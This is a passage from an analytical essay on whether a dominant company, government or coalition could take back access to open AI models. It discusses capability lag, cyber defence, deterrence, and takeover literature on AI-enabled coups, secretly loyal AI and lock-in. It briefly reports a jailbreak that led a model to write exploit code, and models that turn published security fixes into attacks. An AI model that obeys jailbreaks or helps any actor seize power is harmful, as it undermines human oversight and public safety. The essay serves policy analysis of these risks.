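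In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use "critical period" to mean the time between a leader discovering an ability and others gaining it. They expect this period to be short and want governments to use it to prepare defences, whereas a Consolidator would want to make it permanent.

### What happens to the lag when releases stop

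Raschka's figures include a small example of a frozen model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and, with no better open model available, 93 days behind on December 3, so the lag grew by one day each day.

If no one releases anything better, the lag in months of progress at today's pace is:

lag = starting lag + 12 × years × leader's speed

A speed of 1 is today's pace. With a starting lag of three months:

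| Years without releases | Leader at half today's pace | Leader at today's pace | Leader at three times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 15 months | 39 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 27 months | 75 months |
| 5 | 33 months | 63 months | 183 months |

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, 27 months before December 2026. Seventy-five months before December 2026 was September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

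The leader's speed matters far more here than whether today's lag is three months or eight. Starting from eight, the lag after two years would be 32 or 80 months instead of 27 or 75. The leader's speed is also hard to predict. AI that does much of its own research, running on most of the world's new chips, could speed the leader up. But a leader with no serious competitors might slow down, because it would have less reason to spend so much or take risks.

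Mozilla estimates that a leading closed model could do tasks that take a person up to 12 hours, with a 50% chance of success, and that this limit doubles every 5.5 months. Open models reached about eight hours. At that rate, the closed model's limit would reach about 250 hours, or six working weeks, after two more years. A frozen open model could still do eight-hour tasks, but the gap would have grown from about four hours to about 240.

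### Whether defenders need only an adequate model

Defence is the most appealing case for old models. To protect its software, a company only has to find and fix the flaws in its own programs. An old model may be good enough for that, even if it can't beat the Consolidator's AI at everything.

Anthropic's tests after the June 2026 shutdown support this up to a point. Amazon's jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, the older open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating the same exploit.

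This is good evidence that some security work has threshold value, since a model well behind the frontier did it as well as the newest one. But it gives little reason to think K2.7 could protect anyone from Fable 5's full abilities, because the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, Anthropic describes the work as routine defence, and the safeguards were still blocking more dangerous requests.

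The tests of newer models on harder work look much worse for defenders. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws. An old model finds 40, and the hospital fixes them all. The Consolidator's model finds 70, including those 40, so the Consolidator still has 30 ways in and needs only one. An adequate model is enough for defence only if it finds nearly everything the attacker's model would find.

The leader can also protect itself first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had about four months before GLM-5.3, an open model that can also build complete attacks by itself, became available to everyone. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with outside defenders, but a Consolidator could fix its own systems and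 leave everyone else's vulnerable.

Defenders have options that don't require the best model. They can disconnect important machines from the network, remove software they don't need, and keep backups and paper records. An old model can help with all of these measures, but the measures make an organisation slower and more expensive to run.

### Tuning, tools and repeated attempts

People could also get more out of a frozen model than they did when it came out. They can retrain it for a particular job, connect it to better software, or give it more time to work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a set of instructions from its developer. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and probably slightly underestimated them.

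Repeated attempts can help a lot when failure has few consequences. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Open models can also be cheap to run. By AISI's estimate, a run of 100 million tokens on this simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

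However, the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then block the rest. Repeated attempts also help little when a model can't do a task at all, and K3's score of zero out of 41 in the browser test may be an example.

The leader can also use tuning and better tools. If these methods improved frozen models at half today's pace, which seems generous, a three-month lag would grow to 15 months after two years instead of 27. If the leader advanced three times as fast as today, the lag would reach 63 months even with those improvements. As Pilz and colleagues point out, a leader that hits a performance ceiling can still run far more copies of its model than anyone else. That advantage would grow every year as the rest of the world's share of compute shrank.

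### Whether an old model could deter an attack

A country with old models could deter a Consolidator it couldn't defeat if it could do more damage than the Consolidator expected to gain by attacking it or cutting it off.

The best evidence that a lagging model can do real damage comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, by Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026). They tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. The model used these fixes to work out how to attack six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. It was six or seven months behind the frontier in hacking, but it didn't have to find the flaws itself because the fixes showed where they were.

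This advantage might not last. A Consolidator could patch its own systems before publishing the fixes, or never publish them. After two years it would also have had plenty of time to remove the flaws that a 2026 model could find without help, so the old model would be less useful as a cyber weapon against it.

Some older technologies still deter because nobody has found a good defence against them. Nuclear missiles from the 1970s would still destroy cities. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biology could be similar, since even a very capable model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, an old model could remain dangerous for a very long time. But a country that threatened to release a biological weapon would also endanger itself, and would give every other government a good reason to support the Consolidator's search for old models.

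Deterrence also needs someone who can make a believable threat and survive the response. A government with hackers, secure data centres and a stock of open models might be able to do this for a few years. A million people running Qwen3.8 27B on their gaming cards could not, because they have no way to agree on a threat or to call off an attack if the Consolidator gives in. Most of the people they could easily hurt would be ordinary software users.

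### Whether old models would help people organise

Organising is probably the best political use of an old model, because much of a movement's power comes from the people who take part. A model from 2026 could translate a leaflet into twenty languages, explain a new law, keep a strike fund's accounts or plan food for a long occupation. It would do these things as well in 2030 as it does now.

The Consolidator's newer AI would make organising harder in other ways. It could run thousands of false members who behave convincingly for months, and it could imitate a leader's voice too well for an old model to detect. People could protect themselves by meeting in person and admitting only people a member already knows, but this would keep groups small and slow to grow. An old model would have saved the organisers of the 1989 Leipzig march some work, but the march's strength came from the size of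 its crowd.

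## How much dominance a reversal requires

A Consolidator doesn't need to be all-powerful to start taking AI away from people. A company, a national government or a world power could try it, and each would have different means and depend on different helpers.

### Three possible Consolidators

| Consolidator | What it commands | What it must borrow | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with the best models | Its own hosted services and its own future releases | Laws, police, control of networks, and usually chips | Cloud companies, its government, its staff |
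| A government within its borders | Laws, police, and the companies and data centres on its territory | Foreign chips and parts, and foreign developers' agreement to stop publishing | Courts, officials, rival states |
| A state or coalition with decisive power worldwide | Most chips, the factories that make them, and enough force to coerce other governments | The obedience of its own forces and members | Nuclear-armed outsiders, members who change sides |

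The company is by far the weakest, because it can cut off only its own customers and has to obey its government, as Anthropic did in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on the owners of the chips they rent. Google is in a better position because it has its own chips, but it still needs TSMC to make them. A company could probably reverse the diffusion of AI only by first capturing a government or making itself indispensable to one.

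Governments differ in how much access to AI they could take back. The US government can give orders to the companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government can't, but it can stop most of the strongest open releases. A small country without large data centres can do neither. It could still block foreign services and arrest its own citizens for using AI, but this would barely affect neighbouring countries.

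A joint American and Chinese effort would start with nearly all of the world's AI compute, but either partner could wreck it by publishing one good model. A single state with decisive power would not depend on a partner, but it would first have to subdue its nuclear-armed rivals or find a defence against their missiles.

### Whether the question is circular

A sceptic could say that all this asks the wrong question:

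1. If diffusion works, nobody becomes dominant, so nobody is able to reverse it.
2. If somebody has become dominant, diffusion has already failed.
3. Therefore it hardly matters how well diffusion would survive a dominant actor.

This is nearly right for a Consolidator with decisive power everywhere. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. So any open models that people still had under a hostile singleton would, by definition, be unable to threaten its supremacy.

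The argument goes wrong by treating dominance as all or nothing. Suppose a president seizes power in one country while the rest of the world stays divided. Diffusion didn't prevent the takeover, but it hasn't failed completely, because the new ruler controls the country's police and data centres but not what foreign developers publish. A citizen with a smuggled drive could have a model only months behind the frontier. Bostrom lists other limits on the damage a single bad state can do: competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may filter in. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, since there would be no other states.

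A lead can also be large but temporary. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The American monopoly ended because the Soviet Union still had its scientists, factories and uranium.

A temporary lead in AI might work the same way. Two years into the American chip embargo described earlier, everyone else would have only a small share of the world's compute, but most of their chips would still work. If the lead then ended, perhaps because somebody stole the leader's best model, people with chips and saved weights could start rebuilding at once, while people who had only used AI through accounts would have nothing to build on.

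The durability of broad access also matters before anyone is dominant, because it affects whether seeking dominance looks worthwhile. A government that could take AI away from its opponents over a weekend has more reason to try than one that would need ten years and might lose power before it finished.

### What writers on takeover assume about access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. Advanced AI could replace them. The report describes three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to AI that is very good at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking.

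Wider access to AI helps mainly against the last of these. If an army's drones obey only the president, giving citizens equally capable chatbots doesn't give them drones. Even for exclusive access, Davidson and colleagues propose sharing strong capabilities among several independent bodies, which is much narrower than letting everyone download the weights.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is about how long a dominant institution could last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can. Human regimes change because rulers die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, keep many copies to correct errors, and check later decisions against the originals. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same agenda for at least millions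 of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. This assumes that no outsider has enough AI to threaten the institution. The argument is therefore about what might follow a successful reversal, and gives no reason to think that one would succeed.

Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could prevent others from catching up, especially in the areas essential for its security. Such an agency could reverse access selectively, leaving farmers their crop-disease models while restricting the use of AI for weapons, hacking and AI research. Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton by force would be risky while opponents still have significant power, and that wider use of cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

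*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects those opponents to act early. It argues that no major power would let a rival build "superintelligence", meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, without interfering. Other powers would sabotage the project covertly, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

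MAIM depends on rival states having spies, hackers and missiles. It doesn't depend on the public having any AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep advanced chips and weights away from rogue actors. If they are right, a balance of power between governments could survive with very little public access. That would weaken the case for open weights as the main protection against permanent dominance. But such a balance wouldn't protect citizens from their own governments.

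### Whether rivals would act in time

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics of MAIM. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI does AI research entirely by itself, which they call an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

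These two replies are in some tension. For both to hold, a recursion has to be too fast for a rival a few months behind to follow, but slow enough for the rival to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. A recursion that takes about a year could meet both conditions, but nobody knows how long one would take.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state. It would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions.

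However, that protection could eventually work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better monitoring and defences might make covert sabotage infeasible. Rivals would then have only the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls a dangerously unstable situation. A Consolidator would be safest waiting until it had protected its own sites to start an open reversal, while its rivals would be safest interfering before then.

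### The order of the moves

Each open move leads people to expect the next one. The times below are rough, and several are based on the earlier calculations for an American Consolidator.

| Move | Time until it takes effect | What others could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts on hosted models | Hours | Very little, except switch to another provider afterwards |
| Seizing the largest data centres at home | Days | Send the weights abroad |
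| Banning hosting and new releases | Weeks | Download models, move to foreign hosts |
| Withholding new chips | Two or three years | Stockpile, smuggle, repair, build factories, retaliate |
| Searching 100 million homes | About three years | Hide machines, organise, refuse |
| Putting off-switches in most of the world's chips | Five years or more | Keep old chips, buy from other makers |

Suppose a Consolidator begins by closing accounts, and within a day everyone knows. People rush to save copies of open models, and owners of small servers start moving them. Foreign governments stockpile chips, as Huawei did with memory. By the time the Consolidator gets to hardware, the easiest targets are gone.

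A patient Consolidator would begin with the slow measures, such as location checks, off-switches and control over chip supply, because each takes years and has an ordinary justification. It would leave account closures and raids until the last day, since those need almost no preparation. People who watch for mass account closures would then be warned too late to do much. Concentrated control of new chips is a better early sign, though an ambiguous one, because governments also want that control for trade and safety reasons.

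Retaliation is hardest to predict. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined weapons programme. States with weak AI industries might also strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. By the same reasoning, good open models might make such a country less desperate, and taking them away could be dangerous even if the Consolidator had no plans to attack it.

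### Sudden and gradual reversal

A sudden reversal leaves less time for copying, but it makes the Consolidator's intentions obvious and hurts everybody at once. A gradual reversal can affect a few people at a time. The government might first require licences for the largest models, then make hosts liable for misuse, then restrict sales of powerful chips, each time after a real incident. Most people would keep access to a good approved service and might never notice the change.

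Bostrom describes how public support for a singleton could grow. People might slowly come to think that the world needs one to solve problems such as arms races, and a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. An epidemic that investigators traced to an open model could similarly increase support for controls on open weights, and many of the people calling for them would be sincere.

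Nuclear history suggests that a safety justification persuades some governments but not others. In 1946 the United States offered, through the Baruch Plan, to hand its bombs over to international control, but only after inspections and controls were in place everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and went on building its own bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the others got help with civilian nuclear power. Nearly every state eventually joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested one.

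A gradual, safety-based reversal would probably meet less resistance from the public and from smaller states, particularly if they got something in return. A major rival would judge it by who ended up with the power, whatever the stated reasons. A gradual reversal also gives everyone years to save copies of models. This is a bigger problem for a Consolidator that wants to end private use than for one that only wants to stay ahead.

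### The case for keeping reversal possible

Many people worry about the opposite, that society will be unable to withdraw access to AI when it needs to. If a developer publishes a model's weights and researchers discover a month later that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it will be too late to withdraw them.

Something similar happened when hackers obtained a tool that the US National Security Agency had built to break into Windows computers and published it in April 2017. The agency couldn't recall the tool, though it had warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March. In June, attackers used the tool in NotPetya, malware that caused about $10 billion of damage to companies around the world, many of which hadn't installed the fix. Some biological threats might have no equivalent fix.

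This is a strong argument for caution before release but a weaker one for powers to recall models afterwards, because a would-be terrorist is the person least likely to obey a recall. A government that built the means to search every home for one dangerous model would also have much of what a Consolidator needs.

As a compromise, a developer could offer a new model as a hosted service for a trial period of, say, six months, then publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. The developer could easily withdraw the model during those months, when the worst surprises are most likely to appear. Someone who seized power could take back only the newest generation of models, and everyone would still have the older ones.

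The drawback is that a six-month wait would have lengthened Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from about two months to eight in general ability, and from about five to eleven in hacking. The government could also keep extending the trial, so a body independent of the government would have to decide when the trial ended. That body could come under the same pressure as the holders of off-switch keys.

Governments can also narrow the power to withdraw access. For Fable 5, an order could have named a specific danger and expired after a month unless a court renewed it. Such an order would have addressed the government's stated fear about as well as Lutnick's open-ended letter did. These limits would do little against a Consolidator that ignored the courts, but they would force it to break the law openly, and earlier than it might like.
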